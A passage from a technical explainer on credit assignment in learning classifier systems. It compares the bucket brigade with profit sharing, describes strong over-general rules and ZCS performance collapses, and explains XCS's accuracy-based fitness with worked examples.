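R4's extra credit comes from R1 and R3. The calculated strengths undervalue the paths from A by 400 and overvalue the path through R4 by 600. Paths from A make up half of all episodes and the path through R4 makes up a third, so each error averages 200 per episode.

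Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, proves a general version of this balance. The bucket brigade behaves as if the environment gave false payoffs. Across the states that a rule leads to, these have the same average as the true payoffs, but they differ in individual states. Sequences that gain from the difference are "freeloaders", and their gain comes from other sequences that pass through the same rule.

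The proof covers a broader family called temporal-difference methods, which adjust an estimate towards the next estimate instead of waiting for the final outcome. Grefenstette had already noted in 1988 that the bucket brigade is closely related to them. According to Westerdale, freeloading occurs in almost every system that estimates values this way, and it can steadily lower the average payoff. The bias disappears if every state has its own rule, because no estimate then averages good states with bad ones. Many trained policies also learn from temporal-difference estimates, which is a reason to look for the same bias in them. The proof applies to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, and doesn't establish how large the bias would be in a neural network that learns its own features.

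Giving every state its own rule would also defeat the purpose of general rules. Hayashi and Suematsu point out in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs* that a don't-care symbol makes different states look alike to a rule, even when the sensors can tell them apart. The symbols that let a few rules cover many situations therefore also create the mixed averages that R4 depends on.

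### What the bucket brigade does better

Despite the counterexample, Westerdale still called rewarding subgoals a sensible way to reduce noise, the random variation in what a rule receives. In the same 1985 paper, he asked whether the genetic schemes might be "the silly schemes".

Suppose a rule always leads to a second, frequently used rule, which earns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, and both rules bid a tenth of their strength. Under profit sharing, each outcome directly changes the first rule's strength, which averages 500 but typically differs from that by about 115. Under the bucket brigade, the first rule receives the second rule's bids, which vary less because they are based on a running average of its rewards. If the second rule acts many times between the first rule's turns, the first rule's strength typically differs from 500 by only about 26. Profit sharing could match that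 only with a much smaller bid ratio, which would make learning far slower.

The bucket brigade does this by pooling every occasion on which the second rule acts. Pooling helps when those occasions differ only by luck, but it also hides differences that matter, such as the one between states E and F.

The bucket brigade also needs no record of the episode. Holland valued this, though Grefenstette considers the memory savings small. It makes at least as many updates per episode as profit sharing, so it saves no time on an ordinary computer, but its updates are local, which suits a machine with many processors.

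Parallel action matters more, and Grefenstette doubted that profit sharing would work well where many rules act at once. The robot with the charger behind a door shows one reason. If an idle rule acts beside the rule that opens the door, the bucket brigade splits one bid between them. Profit sharing would raise the strength of both towards the full payoff, regardless of how many idle rules were active. It prevents a rule from gaining strength from rewards earned in other episodes, but an idle rule can still gain strength from what other rules do in the same episode.

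Bucket-brigade strengths also show which rules are likely to act in sequence, because the rules in a settled chain end up equally strong. Profit-sharing strengths don't provide this information. For example, if the payoff after state F were 300 instead of 0, R6's strength under profit sharing would lie between 300 and 1,000, while R1 and R3, which always act in the same episodes as R6, would stay at 1,000.

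### Using both measures in RUDI

Grefenstette built a system called RUDI, short for "rule discovery". Like LS-1, it breeds whole lists of rules, but it also keeps a profit-sharing strength and a bucket-brigade strength for every rule. It uses profit-sharing strength to help decide which rule on a list acts when several match, and bucket-brigade strength only to decide where a rule sits on the list.

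A rule's position in the list matters because crossover exchanges runs of neighbouring rules. In a list of 64, a single random cut separates two randomly placed rules about a third of the time, but two neighbours only one time in 63. LS-1 reversed random stretches of the list to bring related rules together, which gave only a slight improvement. RUDI sorts each list by bucket-brigade strength just before crossover, so rules from the same chain tend to be side by side. It then treats the list as a ring and rotates it by a random amount, which lets offspring inherit strong rules from both parents.

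Grefenstette compared RUDI with simpler systems on the grid of 288 states described earlier. The highest payoffs lay in two narrow peaks, so an early wrong turn could make them unreachable. From one corner, the system had to turn right on at least seven of its eight moves to earn the maximum. A system had to choose a move in 256 of the states, but a single-rule system could hold at most 128 rules, so it could not have a separate rule for each. After training, Grefenstette ran each method's final rules for 1,000 episodes, and the table averages five runs.

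| System | What it breeds | How it uses rule strengths | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | – | – | 1,000 |
| RUDI | Lists | Profit sharing to choose actions, bucket brigade to order the list | 943 |
| LS-1 with profit sharing | Lists | Profit sharing to choose actions | 791 |
| LS-1 | Lists | None | 724 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules | To choose actions and to breed | 632 |
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | To choose actions and to breed | 468 |
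| Random moves | – | – | 250 |

Bucket-brigade strengths gave the worst result of any learning system when they determined which rules acted and bred, but they improved the result when they only ordered the list of rules. In RUDI, a wrong bucket-brigade strength can't by itself make a bad rule act or breed, and at worst puts the rule in the wrong place on the list.

Sorting rules by their bucket-brigade strengths sometimes puts them in the wrong place. In the ten-state example, the order is R1, R3, R4, R2, R6, R5, R7. This correctly places R5 and R7 together, but it also places R3 next to R4 because both get their strength from R6, even though R3 and R4 never act in the same episode. RUDI can tolerate such errors because it selects rule lists by the reward they actually receive. Grefenstette found similar results on six other state spaces, most of them easier, and said more tests were needed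 to establish where the method works best.

*Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* describes a variant of the bucket brigade that, like RUDI, combines methods. It adds backwards averaging and "chunking", which joins rules into larger units. The variant brought improvements in limited experiments.

### Where an episode ends

Under profit sharing, a payoff in the middle of a task cuts early rules off from any later payoff. Suppose the ten-state example is changed so that the environment gives a bonus of 50 as soon as R1 acts, and a rival rule at A leads to 300 with no bonus on the way. R1's path now yields 1,050 in total, but the bonus ends the episode, so R1's strength settles at 50 and its rival's at 300. The system then chooses R1 only one time in seven and averages about 407 when it starts in A. Without the bonus, R1's strength would be 1,000 and the average would be about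 838, so adding a reward to the better path roughly halves the system's average. The bucket brigade handles this case correctly because R1 receives both the bonus and the next rule's bid.

A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the end of each episode in advance, as with a whole game of chess. But many tasks, such as a robot keeping itself charged, have no natural end. The safe scheme that Westerdale derived from genetics needs no cuts, because the credit for each payoff fades gradually with the number of steps before it. The program also doesn't have to record the whole episode, since it can keep running totals for each rule. However, the rate of fading now determines how far back credit reaches, as the cut did before. If credit falls by a tenth with each step, a rule ten steps before the payoff gets 35 per cent of the full amount. If it falls by a hundredth, the rule gets 90 per cent,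 but credit also reaches many more rules that had nothing to do with the payoff. This adds noise, and the system has to learn more slowly to average it out.

Hayashi and Suematsu accept slowly converging estimates as the tradeoff for assigning credit correctly when rules can't tell states apart. Their system, GLS, credits each rule with the amount by which later payoffs exceed the long-run average, and breeds whole rule sets. On a task with 16 states, it reached the best possible performance with only four rules, one of which matched every state.

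Another difficulty appears when payoffs arrive throughout a predefined episode. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise SAMUEL, a later system by Grefenstette and colleagues, for crediting the episode's total payoff to every rule that acted, without recording when each one did so. A rule that acts only at the end therefore gets credit for payoffs that arrived before it acted.

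SAMUEL also subtracts the standard deviation of a rule's payoffs from their average. A rule that earned 1,000 three times out of five and nothing the other times would average 600 but have a strength of only about 110. A scheme like this would lower the strength of a rule like R6 for winning in one state and losing in another, which neither scheme in the ten-state experiment does directly.

Bishop and colleagues built a simpler system on the same principle and tested it on FrozenLake, a grid world in which moves can slip in unintended directions. It did at least as well as a version without rule strengths. When the outcomes of moves were highly uncertain, it also outperformed XCS, a widely studied later system that passes credit back step by step. But it used more computation than XCS and bred whole sets of rules rather than single rules, so its advantage can't be attributed to episode-level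 credit alone.

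## Broad rules that live on reward earned elsewhere

R6, the rule in Grefenstette's example that won from state E and lost from state F, is an over-general rule, meaning that its action is right in some of the situations it matches and wrong in others. No other rule matched state F, so R6 did its harm through the credit it passed back. An over-general rule can do more direct harm when it competes with a correct rule, because earning enough where its own action is right can let it outbid the correct rule where its own action is wrong. Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, calls these rules strong over-generals and considers them the Achilles' heel of classifier systems that breed rules by strength.

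### Two states and two rules

Suppose a task has two equally common states, and each episode lasts one step. In state 1, action A earns a reward of 1,000. In state 2, A earns nothing and B earns 100. The population contains a broad rule, "always A", and a correct narrow one, "in state 2, B". As in Grefenstette's version of profit sharing, a rule's strength is a running average of its rewards, and each rule bids a tenth of its strength.

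"Always A" earns 1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, so its strength settles around 500 and it bids 50. The correct rule's strength can never exceed 100, so it bids at most 10. If the highest bidder acts, the system chooses A, the wrong action, on every visit to state 2.

The correct rule then earns nothing because it never acts, and any periodic tax reduces its strength. Even before the tax takes effect, "always A" is five times as likely to become a parent, and the correct rule is a likely candidate for deletion. The system averages 500 per episode, 9 per cent below the best possible average of 550. Someone who watched only the average could easily miss that the system fails in half of its situations.

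The broad rule displaces the correct one when the larger payoff, H, is more than twice the smaller payoff, L, because the broad rule averages H/2 and the correct rule averages L. Raising the payoff for B from 100 to 400 would not prevent this.

The system can still make mistakes when H is less than twice L. Suppose H is 150 and L is 100. If "always A" acted in both states, its strength would average 75, so the correct rule would outbid it in state 2. "Always A" would then act only in state 1, and its strength would climb towards 150. Once its strength passed 100, it would win in state 2 again, earn nothing there and lose strength. Its strength hovers around 100, which is possible only if it acts in state 2 half as often as in state 1. The system is therefore wrong on half its visits to state 2. The errors disappear only when H is no larger than L.

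Choosing the winner by a lottery weighted by bids helps a little in the original example. The correct rule sometimes wins, but the system still chooses A on about 84 per cent of visits to state 2.

The threshold also depends on how common each state is. If state 1 is nine times as common as state 2, "always A" averages nine-tenths of H, so an H of 112 is enough to beat the correct rule's 100. The broad rule therefore wins most easily in rare states. The threshold rises when a rule is broader. If a rule matches ten equally common states and is right in only one, H must be more than ten times L for it to win.

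A third rule, "in state 1, A", could solve the problem. Its strength would approach 1,000, so it would outbid "always A" in state 1. "Always A" would then act only when it fails, and its strength would soon fall below 100, at which point it would stop acting. But the system has to discover the third rule and keep it, and the solution works only if the winning rule alone receives the reward. In Wilson's ZCS, every matching rule that recommends the chosen action shares the reward. "Always A" and the third rule would each receive 500 in state 1, so "always A" would still average 250.

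### Uneven rewards

*Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* (Kovacs, Worthy and Spears, 2001) works out the minimal conditions for such rules and shows that they depend on the reward function, which sets the payoff for each action in each state. In the two-state example, one condition has to cover both states, the right action has to differ between them, and the right action has to pay much more in one state than in the other. Most tasks worth learning meet the first two requirements, so whether these rules can arise usually depends on the payoffs. Kovacs calls this difference in payoffs a bias in the reward function. If both right actions paid 100, "always A" would average 50 and lose to a rule that was always right.

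Kovacs simplified the classifier system so drastically that the analysis is qualitative. It can establish where strong over-general rules are possible, but not how often they take over a running system that also breeds, taxes and deletes rules.

Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding 500 to every payoff including those for mistakes, does not change which rule is stronger. A large enough penalty for mistakes can. If a mistake in state 2 has payoff x, the broad rule is stronger when H + x is more than twice L, so a penalty of more than 800 would protect the correct rule in this example. A designer would need to know the other payoffs in advance to choose that figure.

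In a one-step task, the designer sets the payoffs and can make them even. The designer may have reasons not to, such as wanting a fault detector to prioritize dangerous faults over trivial ones. Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000) consider such reasons in *Strength or Accuracy?* and also show that, except in trivial cases, tasks with several steps have uneven values whatever the designer intends.

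The unevenness in longer tasks comes from discounting. Many systems multiply a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, so a short route to it is worth more than a long one. With a reward of 1,000 and a factor of 0.71, the correct action is worth 1,000 on the last step, 710 on the step before, 504 on the step before that, and only 12 on the fourteenth step from the end. Although the designer specified a single reward, a correct rule earns far more near the goal than far from it.

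Suppose a mistake wastes one step and does no other harm, so that it is worth 0.71 times as much as the right action in the same place. If the two places are equally common, the condition for a takeover becomes H > 1.29 × L. Even neighbouring steps meet this condition, because each step is worth 1.41 times as much as the one before it. A rule that is right on the last step and wrong on the one before it can therefore outbid the correct rule on the earlier step.

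Removing the discount would even out the values, but the system would then learn no preference for shorter routes. Discounting is also only one source of bias, because tasks whose paths end in different rewards have uneven values even without it.

Kovacs finds that strong over-general rules thrive in SB-XCS, a strength-based system, but not in XCS, which chooses which rules to breed by how accurately they predict reward. *On accuracy-based fitness* finds a similar advantage for accuracy in a mathematical model of a one-step task.

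### Exceptions that protect a default rule

Holland wanted to keep some over-general rules. A broad rule that is usually right can replace many narrow ones, as long as something else handles the cases where it is wrong. Researchers call this arrangement a default hierarchy. *XCS-DH*, a 2016 conference paper, gives the example that all dogs are friendly except my neighbour's.

A default hierarchy reduces the number of rules needed for the multiplexer, a standard test problem in which some input bits form an address and the right answer is the value of the data bit at that address. With two address bits and four data bits, a system without defaults needs eight rules, one for each address and value. A default hierarchy needs only five: a default that answers 1, and for each address an exception that answers 0 when the chosen bit is 0. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz point out in *Improving the Performance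 of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System Using a Default* that the eleven-bit version needs nine rules instead of sixteen. Their system breeds whole lists of rules in a fixed order, so an exception can protect the default by coming before it on the list.

A system that breeds single rules has no such order, so an exception can protect the default only by outbidding it. Holland included specificity in the bid to give exceptions that advantage, but the advantage cancels out once strengths settle, because each rule then bids its average income. Smith (2008) reaches the same result in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*.

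In the multiplexer, suppose every right answer earns the same reward and the system picks the winning rule at random, with probability proportional to its bid. The exceptions are always right, so their bids settle at the full reward. The default's bid settles at about 71 per cent of that, because it sometimes wins when an exception should. At that bid, it wins in 41 per cent of the cases meant for an exception, so the system gets about a fifth of all inputs wrong, even though its five rules could answer every input correctly.

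Protecting the default also makes it harder for the exception to keep winning. In the two-state example, the exception to "always A" would be "in state 2, B". While the default acts in both states, its strength is 500. If the exception starts winning in state 2, the default stops failing, and its strength climbs towards 1,000. To keep winning, the exception therefore has to outbid a default with a strength of nearly 1,000.

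One remedy is to count specificity when rules compete but not when calculating their payments, which fits Wilson's finding that specificity should not affect payments. The exception's advantage from being more specific then no longer cancels out. If the highest bidder always acts, the exception keeps winning as long as the ratio of its specificity to the default's exceeds the ratio of the default's payoff to its own. In the multiplexer the payoffs are equal, so the exception only has to be more specific than the default. In the two-state example, it would have to be more than ten times as specific. At seven times, it would win at first, since 7 × 100 is more than the default's strength of 500, but it would start losing again once that strength passed 700.

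Smith blames the instability on bidding that doesn't account for risk. A rule that earns 1,000 half the time bids as much as one that earns 500 every time. Subtracting the standard deviation of a rule's payoffs from their average, as Grefenstette's later system SAMUEL does, would lower "always A" from 500 to zero, below the exception's 100. However, when the exception handles the cases where the default is wrong, the default's payoffs become steady. Its deduction would shrink as its average rose, and it would eventually outbid the exception again.

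*Bucket Brigade Performance*, a conference paper by Riolo (1987), was devoted to default hierarchies. In Wilson's experiments with a simplified system, competition by bids did not encourage default hierarchies to form, although they did form under a somewhat different algorithm. Two decades later, Smith still counted them among the severe weaknesses of classifier systems, and referred readers to Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 review for the many modifications researchers had tried. According to *XCS-DH*, the field abandoned default hierarchies because the credit assignment was so difficult, and XCS, its most popular system, does not support them.

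### Sudden breakdowns in ZCS

Over-general rules can also ruin a system after it has learned its task. Cliff and Ross (1995) came across this in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* while testing a memory of one or two bits that rules could read and set, as Wilson had suggested. They added the memory because ZCS has no message list and can otherwise respond only to its current surroundings.

Their simulated animal searched for food on the same kind of grid as Wilson's and had the same senses. Each trial began on a random empty square and ended at the food, which gave a reward of 1,000. The population held 400 rules, and the discount factor was 0.71. On each step, ZCS chose an action at random, weighted by the total strength of the matching rules that recommended it, and removed a fifth of the strength of every rule in the chosen action's group. It then increased the strength of the group that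 had acted on the previous step by an amount based on the strongest group now matching. Cliff and Ross measured performance by the average number of steps to food over the last 50 trials, and most of their graphs averaged ten runs of 10,000 trials.

With one bit of memory, the animal learned nearly the shortest routes through a maze in which two squares looked identical but required opposite moves. Without memory, it chose between the two moves at random, about equally often, which was slower but much better than wandering. A harder maze, in which four squares looked alike, required two bits, and the system learned that too.

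But performance sometimes collapsed without warning, even when the system had enough memory. An animal that had been taking nearly the shortest routes could return to the level of an untrained one. To find out whether the memory was responsible, Cliff and Ross built a winding corridor of 18 squares with food at one end. Every square had unique surroundings and only one move that led towards the food, so the task required no memory and a lucky wrong move could not mislead the system. Plain ZCS, without any memory, could not learn the task reliably, although Cliff and Ross had expected it to be trivial.

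They then shortened the corridor to find the length at which learning broke down.

| Squares in the corridor | Best possible average steps | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | Learned quickly and stayed good |
| 9 | 5.0 | Temporary lapses |
| 10 | 5.5 | One lapse almost to the untrained level |
| 12 | 6.5 | At worst, more steps on average than random moves would take |
| 13 | 7.0 | Lapses merged into long bad periods |
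| 14 | 7.5 | Average rarely close to the best possible |

Performance changed more abruptly in single runs than the averages show. In single runs in corridors of 13 and 14 squares, the system found nearly optimal sets of rules and then lost them. In one run with 13 squares, the animal did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row, starting around trial 8,520. Adding one or two bits of memory made the results in these corridors significantly worse.

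Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes that reinforce each other. The first is that the genetic algorithm breeds too many rules for the squares near the food. In a corridor of 14 squares, an animal that makes no mistakes crosses the square next to the food on every trial but starts from the farthest square on only one trial in 14. Discounting also makes the reward for the nearest square's rules about 85 times as large as the reward for the farthest square's. Rules for distant squares are therefore weak, and the program deletes them to make room for the offspring of strong ones.

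If the program deletes the last rule for a distant square, it has to write a new one when the animal next arrives there. The program picks the new rule's move at random from eight, so the move is wrong seven times out of eight. The animal repeats a wrong move until the rule is weak enough for the program to try another. This can make one trial very long, but by the end the system has usually found a working move for every square on the way to the food. Cliff and Ross therefore doubted that deletion alone could explain hundreds of bad trials in a row.

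Over-general rules explain the persistence better. The second and seventh squares from the food differ in only two of their eight surrounding squares, but the animal has to go south from the second and north from the seventh. A rule that ignores those two surrounding squares and recommends south applies in both places but is right only in the second.

The payoffs strongly favour this rule. Going south is worth 710 on the second square. On the seventh, the correct move is worth 128, and going south is worth about 65 because it takes the animal back a square. If there are 14 squares and the animal makes no other mistakes, the broad rule acts on the second square in 13 of every 14 trials and on the seventh in 8 of them. Ignoring any division among rules that recommend the same move, it averages about 460, more than three times the 128 that a correct rule for the seventh square can earn.

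Repeated mistakes weaken the broad rule, but it recovers. Every trial ends at the food, and on the way there the animal crosses the second square, where the rule is right and regains strength. The rule can mislead the animal again on a later trial.

A mistaken rule that sends the animal into a tree can last even longer. The animal stays where it is, so the same rule matches again on the next step. If it is the only rule recommending that move and is stronger than its rivals, ZCS takes a fifth of its strength and then returns 71 per cent of that amount as credit for the previous step. The rule therefore loses only about 6 per cent of its strength per step and takes about 39 steps to lose nine-tenths of it. Without the returned credit, this would take about ten steps.

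Cliff and Ross also tested directly whether rules learned near the food would influence moves elsewhere. They trained a population for 5,000 trials on a corridor of four squares and then placed it in the corridor of 18. The system had never encountered the other 14 squares, so it should have had no preference there. Instead it strongly recommended wrong moves on eight of them, and the rules responsible also matched at least one of the four training squares. On the square farthest from the food, an over-general rule happened to recommend the right move.

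This is good evidence that over-general rules carry mistakes from one part of a task to another, but weaker evidence about how much each cause contributed to the collapses. Cliff and Ross followed the collapses step by step, but they did not run the corridors without don't-care symbols, or with a genetic algorithm that bred rules separately for each square. Either test would have helped separate the two causes. Wilson and Goldberg had noted in 1989 that early rules in long chains tend to be weak no matter how often the sequence repeats, partly because chance events along the way make an early rule less likely to lead to the payoff.

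The collapses also occurred in an experiment that used continuous space instead of a grid. A circular animal had to find a small patch of reward that it could not sense, using a single round obstacle as a landmark. Random choices led to an average path of about 790 units, and the ideal was about 20. The average over ten runs was better than random but improved little, because in individual runs the animal kept learning good behaviour and losing it. Cliff and Ross concluded that basic ZCS had poor prospects beyond simple tasks, and suggested that a rule's fitness should depend partly on its accuracy.

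## Judging rules by how well they predict reward

In 1995, Wilson published XCS, a classifier system that ties each rule's fitness to its accuracy. Cliff and Ross suggested the same idea that year. Like Wilson's earlier ZCS, XCS has no message list, but it replaces each rule's single strength with a prediction and a separate fitness. The prediction estimates the payoff that follows the rule's action, and the fitness depends on how accurate that estimate has been. A rule that always earns 100, or even nothing, can therefore have a higher fitness than one that earns 1,000 half the time.

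### From prediction to fitness

On each step, XCS groups the matching rules by the action they recommend. It calculates an expected payoff for each action by averaging the predictions of that action's rules, with more weight on rules with higher fitness. When exploring, it picks an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The rules that recommended the chosen action form the action set, and XCS updates only those rules.

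In a one-step task, the target for the update is the reward. In longer tasks, it is the reward plus the discounted expected payoff of the best action on the next step. Bull identifies this as a form of Q-learning, a standard method for learning what each action is worth in each state. The program then moves each rule's prediction and error part of the way towards their new values:

new prediction = prediction + β × (target − prediction)

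new error = error + β × (|target − prediction| − error)

The constant β is typically 0.2. The error is a running average of how far the prediction has missed, in either direction. XCS converts it into an accuracy between 0 and 1. If the error is below a fixed threshold, the accuracy is 1. Otherwise:

accuracy = scale × (error ÷ threshold)^(−exponent)

As *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) explains, the threshold sets the largest error that the system tolerates. The scale, a number below 1, separates accurate rules sharply from those that just miss the threshold, and the exponent controls how fast accuracy falls as the error grows. Two more steps give the fitness:

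relative accuracy = accuracy ÷ total accuracy of all rules in the action set

new fitness = fitness + β × (relative accuracy − fitness)

Fitness is relative, so a rule competes only with rules that recommend the same action in the same situation. If an action's reward depends on luck, every rule that recommends it will have large error, but the best of them can still have high fitness.

### How XCS handles "always A"

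In the two-state example, A pays 1,000 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, where B pays 100. Suppose XCS tries A equally often in both states, with a threshold of 10, a scale of 0.1 and an exponent of 5. The relevant rules settle at these average values:

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 500 | 500 | 0.00000000032 |
| In state 1, A | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| In state 2, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
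| In state 2, B | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The error of "always A" is 50 times the threshold, so its accuracy is 0.1 × 50^(−5), or about 3 in 10 billion. In both states it shares an action set with a perfectly accurate rule, which gets practically all the fitness. In state 2, the expected payoff of A is therefore a weighted average of 500 and 0, with almost all the weight on 0. This average is far below 1, while the expected payoff of B is 100, so XCS chooses B.

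The rule "in state 2, A" is essential to this result, although it recommends the wrong action and never earns any reward. In a strength-based system, its strength would fall to zero and the program would probably delete it. But without it, "always A" would be the only rule recommending A in state 2. An average over one rule is that rule's prediction, however low its fitness, so XCS would expect a payoff of 500 from A and choose it.

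Lanzi points out that a rule with no competitors in a situation gets high fitness there even if it is inaccurate, and may therefore reproduce. Suppose the rule "in state 2, A" exists but "in state 1, A" doesn't. "Always A" then has a relative accuracy of 1 in state 1 and almost 0 in state 2, so its fitness averages about 0.5. In state 2, the expected payoff of A becomes (0.5 × 500 + 1 × 0) ÷ 1.5, or about 167. That exceeds 100, so XCS still makes the mistake. To avoid it, XCS needs an accurate rule for A in each state.

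Mutation can produce the missing rule by replacing a don't-care symbol in a copy of "always A". Once that rule has learned its prediction, it receives almost all the fitness in state 1.

XCS is designed to learn the payoff of every action in every situation, including the actions it should avoid. This doubles the number of rules needed for the six-bit multiplexer from eight to sixteen, because eight more rules have to predict the zero payoff for wrong answers. In *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems*, Bernadó-Mansilla and Garrell-Guiu propose UCS, which needs fewer rules because it learns only the best action for each situation. However, UCS requires a teacher to supply the right answer.

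XCS favours broad rules indirectly. Its fitness formula doesn't reward breadth, but XCS picks parents from within an action set, and a broad rule belongs to more of these sets. If two rules are equally accurate, the broader one therefore has more chances to reproduce. The pressure towards broader rules should stop where their errors exceed the threshold. According to Bull, Kovacs proposed in 1997 that this could lead XCS to a complete, accurate and maximally general set of rules.

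### The shape of the accuracy function

The accuracy formula above was Wilson's third attempt. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, describe the first two and publish Wilson's explanations of the changes.

The first version, which Wilson replaced before publishing, gave every rule with an error above the threshold the same low accuracy. It could reject inaccurate rules but gave the genetic algorithm little help in improving them, because a rule with an error of 20 scored no better than one with an error of 500.

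The 1995 paper used an exponential function, which multiplies accuracy by a fixed factor for each further increase in error equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.1, an error of 20 gives an accuracy of 0.1 and an error of 30 gives 0.01. Wilson found that this did not separate small errors well enough in tasks with many steps. Far from the reward, discounting makes predictions small, so their errors are small too, and one error could be twice another with little difference in fitness.

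By mid-1998, Wilson had switched to the power function. With an exponent of 5, doubling a rule's error divides its accuracy by 32, whether the error rises from 12 to 24 or from 120 to 240. This applies only above the threshold, since XCS treats all rules with smaller errors as equally accurate.

A steep penalty for inaccuracy matters even when the measure of accuracy is simpler. UCS scores a rule by the share of its answers that are right, raised to a power. Kovacs and colleagues cite an experiment on the eleven-bit multiplexer in which the system never improved on its initial random performance with an exponent of 5, but reached 100 per cent on its training data with exponents of 10 or more. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time has a fitness of 0.59 with an exponent of 5 and 0.35 with an exponent of 10, so the larger exponent gives perfect rules a much bigger advantage over nearly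 perfect ones.

### Accuracy without breeding

Wilson's tests of XCS included the multiplexer. In the six-bit version, the system receives a random string of six bits on each trial and answers 0 or 1, with a reward of 1,000 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Trials alternate between learning trials, where the system answers at random, and measured trials, where it gives its best answer. Performance is the share of right answers in the last 50 measured trials.

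In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber (2004) repeated this test with standard settings and a population of 400 rules. They also ran a version that bred no new rules after creating a random starting population. It kept those rules fixed but updated their predictions, errors and fitness as usual.

| Task | System | Rules | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
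| Six-bit multiplexer | XCS | 400 | 100% |
| Six-bit multiplexer | XCS without breeding | 400 | 100% |
| Eleven-bit multiplexer | XCS | 800 | 100% |
| Eleven-bit multiplexer | XCS without breeding | 800 | about 86% |
| Eleven-bit multiplexer | XCS without breeding | 3,200 | about 98% |

The six-bit results are averages of 100 runs, and the eleven-bit results are averages of 50. On the six-bit task, the version without breeding reached 100 per cent sooner than full XCS.

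Random rules do so well because some of them are accurate by chance. In the experiment, each six-bit input matches about 30 of the 400 rules, and about seven of those are perfectly accurate. Weighting the rules by fitness lets these few determine the answer. On the eleven-bit task, 800 random rules include only about one accurate rule per input, and many inputs have none. With 3,200 rules, there are about four per input.

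These results are strong evidence for fitness-weighted prediction, but they also mean that success on the six-bit multiplexer is weak evidence that XCS breeds good rules. The eleven-bit results are better evidence, because breeding performed better with 800 rules than random generation did with 3,200. Kovacs and Kerber expect that the number of random rules needed will grow too quickly for random generation to be practical.

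### When breeding finds accurate rules

Breeding works best when a partly correct rule is slightly more accurate than a worse one. In the six-bit multiplexer, a rule has to specify both address bits and the data bit they point to. Suppose XCS starts with the rule "always answer 1" and adds these symbols one at a time, beginning with a data bit of 1:

| What the rule specifies | Share of answers that are right | Error | Accuracy compared with "always answer 1" |
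|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 500 | 1 |
| The data bit | 62.5% | 469 | 1.4 times |
| The data bit and one address bit | 75% | 375 | 4.2 times |
| The data bit and both address bits | 100% | 0 | about 3 billion times |

The first added symbol reduces the error by only 6 per cent, but the exponent turns this into a 38 per cent gain in accuracy. The advantage grows with each further symbol, which guides the genetic algorithm toward more accurate rules long before it finds a perfect one.

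In *Bounding Learning Time in XCS*, Butz, Goldberg and Lanzi assume that XCS makes this kind of progress, getting one symbol right after another, and derive a limit on the time it takes to find maximally accurate rules. The limit grows polynomially with the length and complexity of the problem. Testing every possible condition would take exponential time, since each additional input bit triples the number of conditions.

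The model doesn't fit tasks in which partly correct rules have no advantage. In the parity task, the right answer depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. A rule that leaves any bit unspecified is right exactly half the time, so its error stays at 500 until it specifies every bit. The accuracy function therefore doesn't favor incomplete rules that specify more bits, and the system depends on chance to produce fully specified ones.

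In *XCS Cannot Learn All Boolean Functions*, Ioannides, Barrett and Eder applied XCS to digital design verification, which checks circuit designs for errors, and found it inadequate for some binary problems. However, poor settings caused some earlier failures. Nakata reports in *XCS Theory* that settings derived from a 2020 theory let XCS easily solve several problems it had struggled with.

### Over-general rules that still pass

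XCS penalises an over-general rule only if the rule's errors are large and frequent enough to push their running average above a threshold. Suppose a rule earns 115 in one state, where it is right, and 100 in another, where a different action would earn 105. If the states are equally common, the rule predicts 107.5 with an average error of 7.5. That is below the threshold of 10, so XCS gives the rule an accuracy of 1. If no other rule recommends the same action in the second state, XCS chooses that action over the correct one, because the correct rule predicts only 105. The loss here is only 5, but that could be a large share of the payoff in a task with small rewards.

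Rare mistakes can do more damage. Suppose only one in 100 uses of "always A" occurs in state 2. Each failure raises the rule's error to about 200. The successes that follow restore the prediction, and the error falls below 10 again after a little over twenty uses. The rule therefore counts as fully accurate more than three-quarters of the time, although it is wrong on every visit to state 2. While it counts as accurate, it shares the fitness for A about equally with "in state 2, A". The expected payoff of A in state 2 then approaches 500, so XCS may choose A when B would earn 100.

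Real-valued inputs make rare mistakes hard to avoid. Versions of XCS for measurements such as temperature use ranges in their conditions instead of 0, 1 and #. If the right action changes at 0.500, a rule that covers 0.300 to 0.502 is wrong in about 1% of the cases it matches. The end of a range can miss the point where the right action changes by any amount, whereas each position in a binary condition has only three possible symbols.

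Noise can hide larger errors. In the two-state example, suppose each reward is randomly 100 above or below its usual value. "In state 2, B" still predicts 100, but its error rises to 100. A broad rule, "always B", receives an average of zero in state 1 and 100 in state 2, so it predicts 50. Its average error is also about 100, because the noise masks the difference between the states. Accuracy no longer distinguishes the two rules, and the broad rule belongs to more action sets. The mistake is harmless here because A is still far better in state 1 and worse in state 2, but it could matter if A's average reward in state 2 were between 50 and 100.

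*Learning Classifier System Based on Mean of Reward* (Tatsumi, Sato and Takadama, 2017) addresses noise by adjusting the standard for generalization during learning. Its version of XCS uses the mean reward to decide whether a rule is accurate.

Other researchers have added operators that directly target over-general rules. When the average error in an action set is at least twice the population's average, the Specify operator makes a more specific copy of a rule in that set. In one-step tasks, the Absumption operator finds rules that have received both positive and negative rewards, and either replaces them with more specific versions or deletes them. Both operators were originally designed for binary inputs. Versions adapted for real-valued inputs significantly improved accuracy in several tests, especially on tasks that tend to produce over-general rules.

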